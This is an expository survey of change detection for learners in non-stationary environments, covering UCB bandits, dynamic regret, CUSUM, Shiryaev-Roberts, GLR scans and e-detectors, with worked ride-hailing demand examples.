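# Detecting change and re-estimating while learning in a shifting environment

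## Learning in an environment that can change

Online learning is the study of learners that receive data one item at a time and act on their current estimates. Most of the classical theory assumes a stationary environment, in which every observation comes from the same probability distribution, so more data give a better estimate. In practice the distribution often changes, as when a radio channel gets congested in the evening, readers tire of a news story, or a storm doubles the demand for taxis. Some of the learner's data are then out of date. Statisticians have studied how to detect such changes since the 1950s, when E. S. Page devised the cumulative-sum test. Later work has addressed which data to discard, how to keep collecting data on options that look bad, and what to do when the change comes from people who respond to the learner.

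### How old data bias an average

*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) uses the example of a ride-hailing company that counts requests in one district in five-minute slots and positions its drivers according to its estimate of demand. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that requests average 10 per slot for the first 80 slots, then the mean jumps to 20, but the company keeps averaging all counts since the start.

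| Slots since the jump | Expected running average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 |
| 320 | 18 | 2 |
| 720 | 19 | 1 |

If the average includes m observations from before the jump and n from after it, it differs from the new mean by Δ·m/(m + n), where Δ is the size of the jump. In the example, less than seven hours of old data leave the estimate off by one request per slot two and a half days after the jump.

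Throwing the old data away removes this bias but makes the estimate noisier. Suppose single counts scatter around their mean with a variance of 25. Twenty slots after the jump, the full average has an expected squared error of 8² + 25/100 = 64.25, while an average of only the 20 new counts has a much smaller error of 25/20 = 1.25. If the mean had never moved, the full average would have had an error of only 0.25, and discarding the old data would have made the error five times larger. For a jump of 1 instead of 10, the full average has an error of 0.8² + 0.25 = 0.89, which is still below 1.25. The break-even jump is 1.25 requests, and below that size the company does better, at this point, to keep data that it knows to be out of date. Gafni and colleagues build their method on this tradeoff, arguing that a learner should not try to detect every change.

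A missed change can do harm later, though, by hiding the next change. If mean demand is 10 for 80 slots and 20 for the next 80, and the company misses the jump, its records average 15. If demand then settles at 15, comparing new counts with the old average shows no difference, although the mean has just dropped by 5. Gafni and colleagues call this endogenous confounding, because the learner's failure to discard old data distorts the average used in the next test.

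### Change-points, drift and noise

A change-point is a time at which the distribution that generates the observations changes. An environment is piecewise stationary if it changes abruptly at unknown times and stays constant in between. N change-points divide T rounds into N + 1 segments, so the table above describes N = 1. The other standard model is drift, in which the environment changes gradually. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, divide the field into these two models and note that the drift model comes with a variation budget, a cap on the total change in the environment.

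Researchers on data streams use the wider term "concept drift", which also covers sudden changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) illustrates the kinds of drift with a woman who reads the news. Her interests change suddenly when she is assigned to write about meat prices in New Zealand. They change gradually when she thinks of buying a flat, as her interest in real estate grows alongside her old interests for a while. Gradual drift is hard to recognise early because the first few items from the new source look like random noise. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, each so close to the last that the change shows only over a long period.

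Noise is scatter around a mean that has not moved, and a learner should not react to it. It should also ignore a single outlier, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explicitly excludes from concept drift.

The line between noise and change depends partly on how the environment is described. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, imagine an option whose chance of giving a reward of 1 is redrawn every round, as either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Described this way, the reward distribution changes about every second round. But the rewards look exactly like tosses of a fair coin, whose distribution never changes. No data could show which description is correct, and the learner doesn't need to know, because what it learns in one round doesn't help it predict the next. Detecting a change is useful only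 if the change lasts long enough for the learner to use new data.

The slow convergence of the learner's estimate can also look like a change in the environment. With the earlier variance of 25, the standard error is 2.5 for an average of 4 counts and 0.5 for an average of 100. An average that falls from 13 to 10 in the first few hours is therefore quite compatible with a constant mean of 10. In the table, the running average climbs for days after one abrupt jump, so anyone who watched only the average would mistake the jump for drift. This is why detectors compare recent observations with older ones instead of tracking how the estimate moves.

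Some differences over time are predictable, such as the nightly lull in demand. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) recommends treating these as context, which in the taxi case means keeping separate estimates for day and night. The paper also notes that the two fields use "nonstationary" differently. In probability theory, predictable differences of this sort make a process nonstationary, whereas bandit researchers use the word whenever the hidden state of the environment may differ from one round to the next.

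### The bandit problem and the UCB rule

Ride requests arrive regardless of what the company believes about them, but many learners see only the results of their own choices. The standard model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K arms and sees only that arm's reward. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) mentions a radio user looking for a free channel and a website deciding which stories to show. Exploitation means playing the arm with the best record so far, and exploration means playing another arm to learn more about it. A learner that only exploits may never find a better arm, but exploring too often reduces its total reward.

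The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, handles the trade-off with a single score per arm. For rewards between 0 and 1, a common version of the score in round t is

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average reward of arm i so far and nᵢ the number of times the learner has played it. The learner plays the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the plays of that arm add up.

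Suppose that after 100 rounds arm A has an average of 0.6 from 90 plays and arm B has an average of 0.4 from 10. The bonuses are about 0.32 and 0.96, so the scores are 0.92 and 1.36, and UCB plays B despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 0.4, UCB plays it about 25 more times before its score falls below A's. Over a long run in a stationary environment, UCB plays the bad arms less and less often, and the total loss compared with always playing the best arm grows only as the logarithm of T.

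### Regret against a fixed arm, and dynamic regret

That loss is called the regret. While the mean rewards don't change, one arm is best throughout, so the definition is unambiguous. Once they can change, the learner can be compared with two natural benchmarks. Let μₜ(i) be the mean reward of arm i in round t, and Iₜ the arm the learner plays in that round.

- Regret against the best fixed arm: maxᵢ Σₜ μₜ(i) − Σₜ μₜ(Iₜ). The rival picks one arm with hindsight and keeps to it.
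- Dynamic regret: Σₜ [maxᵢ μₜ(i) − μₜ(Iₜ)]. The rival plays whichever arm is best at that moment.

For a learner that randomises, both take the expected value.

Suppose a learner has two arms and 1,000 rounds. Arm A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and 0 afterwards, and arm B does the opposite. Each arm gives 500 in total, so a learner that always plays A has zero regret against the best fixed arm. But it receives nothing in the last 500 rounds, when B would have given 1 each time. Its dynamic regret, which is measured against the best arm in each round, is therefore 500, half of the reward it could have received. Dynamic regret is never smaller than regret against the best fixed arm, as *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) points out, because its benchmark can switch arms.

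Dynamic regret can be too strict a standard. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy pair the option with the redrawn odds with a second option that pays 1 with probability 0.8. A rival who sees each redraw takes the first option when it is certain to pay and the second otherwise, averaging 0.9 per round. Learners can't foresee the redraws, so even the best possible learner averages only 0.8 and has a dynamic regret of 0.1·T after T rounds. Dynamic regret can distinguish good learners from bad ones only when the environment stays the same long enough to be learned.

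### Where the changes come from

Both kinds of regret take the sequence of means as given. This is reasonable when the changes come from the outside world. Gafni and colleagues list weather, public events and transit disruptions as causes of changes in ride requests. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) gives the example of the number of users within range of a radio channel, which can vary dramatically with the time of day.

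The learner's own decisions can also change the environment. A shop that holds a sale whenever stock piles up may teach its customers to wait, which lowers the demand it later measures at full price. Opponents also react to the learner, but they do so to gain from its mistakes. Spammers reword their messages once a filter starts to catch them, and tax evaders move money to wherever inspectors have stopped looking. When the environment reacts in either way, different actions by the learner would have led to different rewards, so the sums above no longer measure how much its choices lost. How hard the problem becomes depends on whether an opponent fixes its moves in advance or chooses them after watching the learner.

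### Passive and active adaptation

Plain UCB performs badly even when the changes come from the world. Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms over 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 gave a reward with probability 0.5 throughout, and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 3 started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB found the rise quickly because it had seldom played arm 3, so the arm's exploration bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to arm 1 because the good rounds kept arm 3's average high. If UCB had played arm 3 in all 2,000 good rounds, it would need 8,000 more plays at 0.4 to bring the arm's average since round 3,000 down to 0.5, and the simulation had only 5,000 rounds left.

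Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove that a single change can be enough to make UCB's regret grow in proportion to the length of the run. In one example that meets the conditions of their construction, two arms give no reward for the first 1,200 of 10,000 rounds, so UCB plays each 600 times. From then on, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0.18. The arms' scores are tied at this point. If the random tie-break selects arm 2, its average starts to rise, while arm 1's score is still based on 600 zeros and never catches up. UCB plays arm 2 for the remaining 8,800 rounds and loses 0.82 in each, about 7,200 in total. In general, with K arms and T rounds, the worst-case dynamic regret is more than 0.3·(1 − 1/K)·T whenever T exceeds 32·K·ln T. The case is artificial, and it shows a limit on what UCB can guarantee rather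 than how it usually performs.

Methods for learning in a changing environment fall into two broad families, passive and active. Passive methods continually discount older observations, whether or not anything has changed, by giving them less weight or by averaging over a window of recent rounds. Active methods keep their data, run a test for change alongside the learner, and restart the learner when the test signals a change. Liu, Lee and Shroff count a learner that restarts on a fixed schedule as passive, whereas Gerogiannis and colleagues group it with the restarting methods.

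In the taxi example, a window of 20 slots is free of bias 20 slots after the jump, without having to detect it. But its squared error stays at 1.25 for as long as demand is constant, while a full average would keep improving. An active method uses the full average in quiet periods, but it depends on a test that may raise a false alarm or respond late. It should therefore help most when changes are large and rare. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (2019) gives the usual advice to use passive methods for gradual change and active ones for abrupt change. Gafni and colleagues compared the two on a record of processor use in Amazon's data centres. Their test-and-restart method had a lower total error than a sliding window and a discounted average, both tuned to the data beforehand, and the largest difference came after a big jump near the end. This result comes from a single record,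 and its jumps suit a method that restarts.

Proofs for active methods in bandit problems tend to assume that changes are easy to find. Liu, Lee and Shroff assume that consecutive changes are far enough apart for the learner to sample every arm, and that every shift in a mean exceeds a known minimum size. Even then, a detector may lack data, because each arm needs its own detector and each round supplies an observation to only one. If a learner with ten arms has settled on one of them, the detectors for the other nine receive almost no data.

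## Detecting a change between two known distributions

The simplest version of the detection problem has one stream of data and no arms to choose between. The learner receives observations X₁, X₂, …. The first ν come independently from a density f₀, and the rest come independently from a different density f₁. The learner knows f₀ and f₁ but not ν. After each observation, it either raises an alarm or waits for the next observation. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection and can prove that a particular detector is the best possible for it.

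### False alarms and delay

Walter Shewhart's control chart, devised for factory quality control, raises an alarm when a single measurement passes a fixed limit. Suppose the observations are Gaussian with variance 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 1.

| Alarm limit | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean delay after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 6 |
| 3 | 741 | 44 |
| 3.72 | 10,000 | 305 |

A higher limit makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. This trade-off applies to every detector because the two distributions overlap, so f₀ will sometimes produce a run of observations that looks like f₁. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) mentions the extreme case of a detector that raises its alarm before the change, which has no delay but gives a false alarm.

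Let τ be the number of the observation at which the alarm comes. The average run length is E∞[τ], the expected value of τ when no change ever happens. For the detectors below, the time to a false alarm has a roughly exponential distribution, so a detector with an average run length of 10,000 still has about a one in ten chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations.

The detection delay is τ − ν, and its expected value depends on when the change comes and on the data before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, note that no detector with a given average run length minimises the expected delay for every ν at once. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore used the worst case:

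sup over ν of ess sup Eν[(τ − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, Xν].

Here Eν is the expected value when the change comes after observation ν, and the plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as a delay of zero. The essential supremum is the longest expected delay over all possible earlier observations, ignoring sets of observations with probability zero. *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) used a milder measure, the largest value over ν of Eν[τ − ν | τ > ν], which averages over the earlier observations instead of taking the worst ones.

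Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian version from the early 1960s assumes that the learner also knows how likely a change is. If no change has happened yet, one happens before the next observation with probability ρ. The false-alarm probability is then

P(τ ≤ ν) = Σₙ ρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ · P∞(τ ≤ n), with n running from 0 upwards,

and the aim is to minimise the expected delay E[(τ − ν)⁺] while keeping this probability below a limit α. The best rule tracks the probability pₙ that the change has already happened, given the data so far, and raises an alarm once pₙ reaches a fixed level. With a level of 0.99, the alarm is false at most 1% of the time. Without a distribution for ν, the false-alarm probability has no definite value. A detector with a finite average run length will almost certainly raise a false alarm if the change comes late enough.

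Veeravalli and Banerjee report that George Moustakides connected these measures by imagining an opponent who chooses when the change happens. Lorden's delay applies if the opponent sees the observations before choosing. Pollak's applies if the opponent knows how well the detector performs but can't see the observations, and Shiryaev's applies if the timing follows a fixed distribution. Lorden's measure is therefore the cautious choice, and it is pessimistic when the change doesn't depend on the observations.

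### CUSUM

Shewhart's chart uses only the latest observation. In 1954 Page proposed adding up the evidence from past observations as well. The evidence in one observation x is its log-likelihood ratio, z = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive when x is more probable under f₁ than under f₀. Because the observations are independent, the total evidence that a change came immediately after observation k, compared with no change, is the sum of z from observation k + 1 to the latest observation n.

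The learner doesn't know k, so it uses the value that gives the largest sum:

Wₙ = max over 0 ≤ k ≤ n of (zₖ₊₁ + … + zₙ).

Taking k = n leaves nothing to add, so Wₙ is never below zero. Each new observation adds the same zₙ to every sum that began earlier. If even the best of these turns negative, the empty sum is larger and the count starts again from zero. This gives Page's rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

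Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ), W₀ = 0, with an alarm when Wₙ ≥ b.

The reset matters because z is negative on average before the change. For unit-variance Gaussian data whose mean rises from 0 to Δ, z = Δ·x − Δ²/2. With Δ = 1, a sum without resets would be about −500 after 1,000 pre-change observations and would need about 1,000 post-change observations to return to zero.

After the change, the average of z is the KL divergence,

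D = ∫ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) dx,

which measures how much evidence each new observation adds on average. For the Gaussian shift it is Δ²/2, so halving the shift leaves a quarter of the evidence.

Suppose the ride-hailing company knows that requests average 10 per slot with a variance of 25, and wants to detect a rise to 15. This is a shift of one standard deviation, and if the counts are roughly Gaussian, z = (count − 12.5)/5. In these made-up data, the rise comes after slot 5.

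| Slot | Count | z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 12 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 19 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 10 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes in slot 10, after five slots of higher demand. No count is more than two standard deviations above the old mean, so a Shewhart chart with a limit of three would have missed the rise. CUSUM also estimates that the change came after slot 5, when W was last at zero. But a threshold of 3 is low and would produce a false alarm about every 120 slots, or ten hours. For an average run length of 10,000 slots, about five weeks, the company would need a threshold of about 7.4.

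### The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic

CUSUM uses only the most likely change time. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times. With Lₜ = f₁(Xₜ)/f₀(Xₜ), it is

Rₙ = Σₖ Lₖ · Lₖ₊₁ · … · Lₙ, with k running from 1 to n,

which the learner can update by Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)·Lₙ, starting from R₀ = 0. It comes from Shiryaev's Bayesian rule. If one divides the odds that the change has happened by ρ and lets ρ shrink to zero, the result is Rₙ.

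On the ten counts above, R takes the values 0.4, 1.9, 2.6, 1.0, 1.5, 6.1, 7.8, 32.4, 20.2 and 95.2. The threshold is easy to set. While nothing has changed, L averages 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per observation. The average run length therefore equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is at least the threshold. A threshold of 90 guarantees an average run length of at least 90 slots and would also have raised the alarm in slot 10.

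CUSUM has a smaller worst-case detection delay than Shiryaev-Roberts. Shiryaev-Roberts has the smallest possible average delay when the change happens far in the future and the learner restarts the detector after every false alarm. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, 2009) computed both kinds of delay for Gaussian data and found a significant difference only for small changes.

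### The shortest possible delay

Lorden proved that among all detectors with an average run length of at least γ, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

log γ / D,

and that CUSUM with a threshold of log γ achieves it. The ratio of the true minimum to this formula tends to 1 as γ grows. His result assumes independent observations, known f₀ and f₁, and a KL divergence that is positive and finite.

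CUSUM does this well because it acts as many tests running side by side, with a new one starting at every observation. Each test adds up z and raises an alarm if its sum reaches log γ. Before the change, each test's likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. Lorden showed that this bound makes the average time to the first false alarm at least γ. The test that starts with the first observation after the change gains D per observation on average, so it reaches log γ after about log γ / D observations. Another test may reach it sooner, which would shorten the delay.

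The other half of the proof shows that no detector can do better. Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch a version by Tze Leung Lai. If the average run length is at least γ, then at some point the chance of a false alarm in the next m observations is at most m/γ. Suppose the change comes at that point. The next m observations carry about m·D of evidence, so they are about e^(mD) times as probable after a change as without one. The chance of an alarm within m observations is therefore at most about e^(mD)·m/γ. For large γ, this bound stays close to zero until m is nearly log γ / D.

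Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the need for a large γ. For any γ, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any detector that meets the constraint, provided its threshold makes the average run length exactly γ. The result still assumes independence and known distributions. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) cautions that the optimality results apply to the exact log-likelihood ratio and don't carry over to detectors that approximate it.

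For an average run length γ of 10,000, log γ is 9.21. The table compares Lorden's formula for unit-variance Gaussian data with a closer approximation and with Shewhart's chart.

| Shift in the mean | D | log γ / D | Closer approximation for CUSUM | Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 305 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 460 | 217 | 4,600 |

Lorden's formula is a first-order approximation that overestimates the delay for the small shift by more than a factor of two. A closer approximation treats the sum as moving continuously instead of in jumps. The average run length is then (eᵇ − b − 1)/D and the worst-case delay is (e⁻ᵇ + b − 1)/D. A run length of 10,000 needs b to be about 8.5 for the larger shift and 5.3 for the smaller one, both below log γ. With separate observations, the actual threshold should be about 1.17·Δ lower because the sum jumps past it. A threshold of log γ is safe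 but higher than necessary. For the shift of 0.2, it would space false alarms more than half a million observations apart.

The first-order formula can also underestimate the delay. For Shiryaev's rule, the formula is log(1/α)/(D + |log(1 − ρ)|), where α is the false-alarm probability. In a simulation that Veeravalli and Banerjee present, with a shift of 1, ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.0056, the average delay was 13.9 observations, but the formula gives 10.2. Both formulas are more useful for seeing how the delay grows than for predicting its exact length. Multiplying the average run length by ten adds about 2.3/D observations to the delay, whereas halving the shift makes detection take roughly three to four times as long.

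### When the assumptions fail

Designing a CUSUM requires knowing the size of the change. If the company designs it for a shift of 1 but the mean rises by only 0.2, z = x − 0.5 still has a negative average of −0.3 after the change. The sum keeps falling back to zero, and only a chance run of high counts triggers an alarm. With an average of 10,000 observations between false alarms, the continuous approximation gives a delay of about 890 observations, compared with 217 for a CUSUM designed for the actual shift and with the same false alarm rate.

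An error in f₀ is at least as serious. If the company's estimate of the old mean is 0.1 standard deviations too low, a typical error for an average of 100 counts, the average run length falls from 10,000 to about 2,800 for the detector designed for a shift of 1, and to about 700 for the one designed for 0.2. Most of the theory does not account for this because it fixes the false-alarm rate at one given pre-change distribution, as Mei observes in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (2006). When the learner knows only a range of possible distributions, it can sometimes run CUSUM on the pair that is hardest to tell apart. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) gives conditions under which this minimises the worst-case delay over the range, although the delay is longer than that of a CUSUM designed for the true distributions.

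The data may also be dependent, for example when busy slots tend to follow each other. CUSUM then counts partly repeated evidence as new. Suppose each count's deviation from the mean has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with each further slot. The variance of a long sum is then three times that of independent counts, and the average run length of the detector for a shift of 1 drops from 10,000 to the order of 100. A learner that knows the dependence can correct for it by computing each z from the probabilities of the new observation given the earlier ones. Lai proved that this version is still asymptotically optimal if the average evidence per observation settles to a constant, which replaces D in Lorden's formula.

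The theory also assumes a single, lasting change. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the usual criteria may not suit temporary changes, because an alarm raised after the change ends can be as bad as no alarm. If demand surged for two hours, or 24 slots, CUSUM would usually detect a surge of one standard deviation in time, but a surge of 0.2 standard deviations would end long before the expected alarm. The same detector would miss a fall in demand, which keeps the sum near zero. The company can run a second CUSUM to detect falls, but this would roughly double the number of false alarms.

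CUSUM's guarantees are stated in observations, and the learner may not get one in every round. Skipping some observations need not lengthen the delay much if the learner chooses well which to skip. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of Shiryaev's rule that stops taking observations while pₙ is low. Meanwhile, the known chance of a change slowly raises pₙ, and the learner starts observing again once pₙ passes a second, lower threshold. For Gaussian data and moderate false-alarm probabilities, this rule cut the number of observations before the change by more than half and lengthened the delay by less than 10%. Skipping observations on a schedule fixed in advance did substantially worse. In a bandit problem, the gaps between observations of an arm can be long. If the learner plays an arm once every 50 rounds, the 15 observations that CUSUM needs to detect a shift of 1 take 750 rounds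 to collect.

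## Detecting a change when the distributions are unknown

Suppose the ride-hailing company opens in a new district. It doesn't know the average demand there, and knows even less about demand after a future change, so it can't compute the likelihood ratios that CUSUM adds up. Estimating the old mean and then running CUSUM is risky because even a small error in the estimate can make false alarms several times as frequent. Instead, the company can use a generalized likelihood ratio scan, which compares averages within the data; an e-detector, which requires only an upper limit on the old mean; or a Bayesian filter, which averages over the possible means and change times.

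### Scanning every possible split

If the company suspects that demand changed after its first m counts, it can compare their average x̄ with the average ȳ of the n counts that followed. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ, the comparison is

Z = √(mn/(m + n)) · |x̄ − ȳ| / σ.

The square root adjusts for the noise in the two averages, so if there is no change, Z behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable for any m and n. Z²/2 is also the log of a likelihood ratio. The numerator uses the best-fitting mean on each side of the split, and the denominator uses the single mean that best fits all the data. Statisticians call this a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) because it uses fitted means instead of known ones. The scan computes Z for every split and raises an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold.

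In the CUSUM example, the ten counts were 8, 14, 12, 6, 11, 17, 13, 19, 10 and 20, with σ = 5. The largest Z is 1.77, for the split after slot 5, where the averages are 10.2 and 15.8. The scan therefore finds the same change time as CUSUM but does not require either mean. The evidence for a change is weak, though. For a single split chosen in advance, Z would reach 1.77 by chance about 8% of the time, and the probability is higher for the scan because it takes the largest Z from nine splits.

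The scan tests t − 1 splits in round t, so after 100 rounds it has made 4,950 comparisons. On average, about 13 of these would pass a fixed threshold of 3 by chance. They tend to cluster because neighbouring splits share most of their data, but a fixed threshold will still eventually produce a false alarm.

To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α, the threshold has to rise. For Gaussian data, a single Z passes b with probability at most e^(−b²/2). If the threshold in round t is

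bₜ = √(2 log(t³/α)),

each comparison has at most an α/t³ chance of passing, so round t as a whole has at most an α/t² chance. Summed over all rounds from the second onwards, this is less than 0.65·α. The increase is slow. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 6.1 after 100 slots and 8.0 after 10,000.

Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, prove a similar result for independent data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their threshold for the unscaled difference, σ·Z, is 2^(3/2)·σ·√log(t/α), where σ is now a bound on the scatter. They did not try to find the smallest constant, and they recommend setting the threshold by simulation if pre-change data are available. A threshold that is too high delays detection. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, found that an approximation in an earlier GLR test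 for Gaussian data made the test too conservative even after many observations, and that a corrected version detected changes faster.

### Changes that come too early

A learner that doesn't know the old mean needs enough old data to estimate it. However long the company waits after a change, the factor √(mn/(m + n)) stays below √m. With the threshold above, α = 0.01 and a shift of one standard deviation, the scan needs about 52 new counts to detect the change if there were 500 counts before it, and about 66 if there were 100. These figures ignore noise. If there were only 50 counts before the change, the expected difference never reaches the threshold, because the threshold keeps rising while the factor levels off.

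The delay bound by Yu and colleagues has a matching condition. With probability at least 1 − α, the scan raises its alarm within a constant times

(σ²/Δ²) · log(m/α)

observations of the change, provided that m·Δ²/σ² exceeds a larger constant times log(m/α). They also show that no method can improve on this delay by more than a logarithmic factor. The bound has the same form as Lorden's formula for known distributions. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) also requires a minimum stretch of pre-change data for its GLR test.

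Maillard (2019), in *Sequential change-point detection*, had already derived a delay bound with explicit constants for this kind of scan, and noted that some changes are undetectable by any method that performs uniformly well. Yu and colleagues say his work heavily inspired theirs, but they call the probability argument behind his bound doubtful and replace that argument with a sum over splits like the one above. For data between 0 and 1, *Non-asymptotic analysis of a sequential rupture detection test* measures the difference between averages by the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with those averages, and builds a bandit algorithm on this version of the scan.

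### The cost of scanning

With running totals, each comparison takes little computation, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of observations. A week of five-minute slots requires about 2 million comparisons and a year about 5.5 billion, whereas CUSUM needs one update per slot. A computer can manage this for one district, but perhaps not for thousands of districts or for data that arrive every millisecond.

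The company could scan only the last few hundred slots, but a short window misses small changes, and the best length depends on the unknown size of the change. It could instead test only splits that lie 1, 2, 4, 8, … observations back, which leaves 17 comparisons per slot after a year. If plenty of old data are available, this roughly doubles the delay at most, because the next power of two is never more than twice the number of new observations needed.

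### Betting against "no change"

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) replaces the likelihood ratio with the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the data will stop following the old pattern. If nothing changes, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 no matter what rule decides when to stop. A nonnegative process with this property is called an e-process. Likelihood ratios between known distributions are e-processes, but so is the wealth from bets that require much less knowledge.

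Since the change could come at any time, the e-detector starts a new bet with 1 unit at every observation. Let Vⱼ(n) be the wealth after observation n of the bet that started with observation j. The detector adds up the wealth of all bets,

Mₙ = V₁(n) + V₂(n) + … + Vₙ(n),

and raises an alarm when Mₙ ≥ 1/α.

The average run length is then at least 1/α. Let τ be the time of the alarm when nothing changes. If τ has a positive chance of being infinite, its mean is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, whether the detector is still running when bet j starts depends only on earlier data, and from then on the bet has an expected wealth of at most 1. Adding up the bets gives

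E[M_τ] ≤ P(τ ≥ 1) + P(τ ≥ 2) + P(τ ≥ 3) + … = E[τ].

The expected wealth can't exceed the expected amount put in. At the alarm, M_τ is at least 1/α, so E[τ] ≥ 1/α. The proof works for any finite α, and setting the threshold requires no simulation.

For a rise in the mean, Shin and colleagues use the bet

L = 1 + λ(X/μ₀ − 1),

where μ₀ is the highest mean allowed before the change and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of wealth at stake. Each observation multiplies the wealth of every active bet by L. As long as the expected value of X given the past is at most μ₀, L averages at most 1. The learner can then update the sum in the same way as the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, with this L in place of the likelihood ratio. Shin and colleagues scale their data to lie between 0 and 1, but for detecting a rise it is enough that X can't be negative, so the bet also works for request counts.

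If the company knows only that demand averages at most 10 per slot, it can set μ₀ = 10 and λ = 0.5, which gives L = 0.5 + count/20. On the ten counts above, M reaches 4.9 after slot 5 and 27.7 after slot 10. Without a change, M would average at most 10 after ten slots. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which uses both distributions, reached 95.2 on the same counts.

Shin and colleagues bound the worst-case delay by

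log(1/α)/g + v/g² + 1,

where g and v are the mean and variance of log L after the change. This assumes that the new observations are independent of each other and of the old ones, and that g is positive. If demand rises to 15, g is about 0.20. For an average run length of 10,000 the bound is then about 48 slots, compared with a delay of 15 for CUSUM with both distributions known. If the company is less sure of the old mean and sets μ₀ = 12, the bound doubles to about 97. Setting μ₀ too low is worse, since the bets can then make money without a change and the guarantee no longer holds.

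The guarantee doesn't require the old observations to be independent or to have the same distribution, and the company doesn't need to know their variance. But their expected value must stay below μ₀ given everything that has happened so far. If busy slots tend to follow each other, demand can average 10 overall but have an expected value of 15 after a slot with 20 requests. The company would then need to raise μ₀ or let it depend on recent counts.

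### Choosing the stakes

The best λ depends on the unknown distribution after the change. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the learner can run many values of λ in parallel and average their wealth. With K equally weighted values, the average reaches the threshold by the time the best value's wealth is K times the threshold, which adds at most about (log K)/g to the delay. Using the largest wealth at each moment instead of the average would be faster, but the proof generally fails.

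Shin and colleagues tried this on the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from the 2010–11 to the 2017–18 season. They wanted to detect an improvement from an average of −1 or less to an average above 1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, about 12 seasons. They assumed that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. Their detector averaged over 190 values of λ and raised its alarm on 10 March 2015, during the first season after LeBron James returned to the team. A version that takes the largest bet instead of the sum, with the same threshold, raised its alarm on 6 February 2016. This version is never faster at the same threshold, but its threshold can often be lowered if the learner knows enough about the old distribution. The method worked without a model of basketball scores, but its delay can't be measured exactly because nobody knows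 when the team's true average changed.

Other bets detect changes that do not affect the mean. Shin and colleagues list bets against symmetry, the independence of two streams, and the equality of two streams' distributions.

### E-detectors with no limit on the old mean

The user of the basketball detector must specify which averages count as old and which as new. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes this requirement. Its method needs only a family that contains both the old and new distributions, such as all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

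For each distribution R in the family, the detector starts a new bet at every observation against the hypothesis that R generated all the data, and adds up the wealth from these bets. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these sums over all R reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed, the true distribution is in the family, so the smallest sum can't exceed the true distribution's sum. The average run length is therefore still at least 1/α. By the same argument, the chance of a false alarm within the first k observations is at most k·α.

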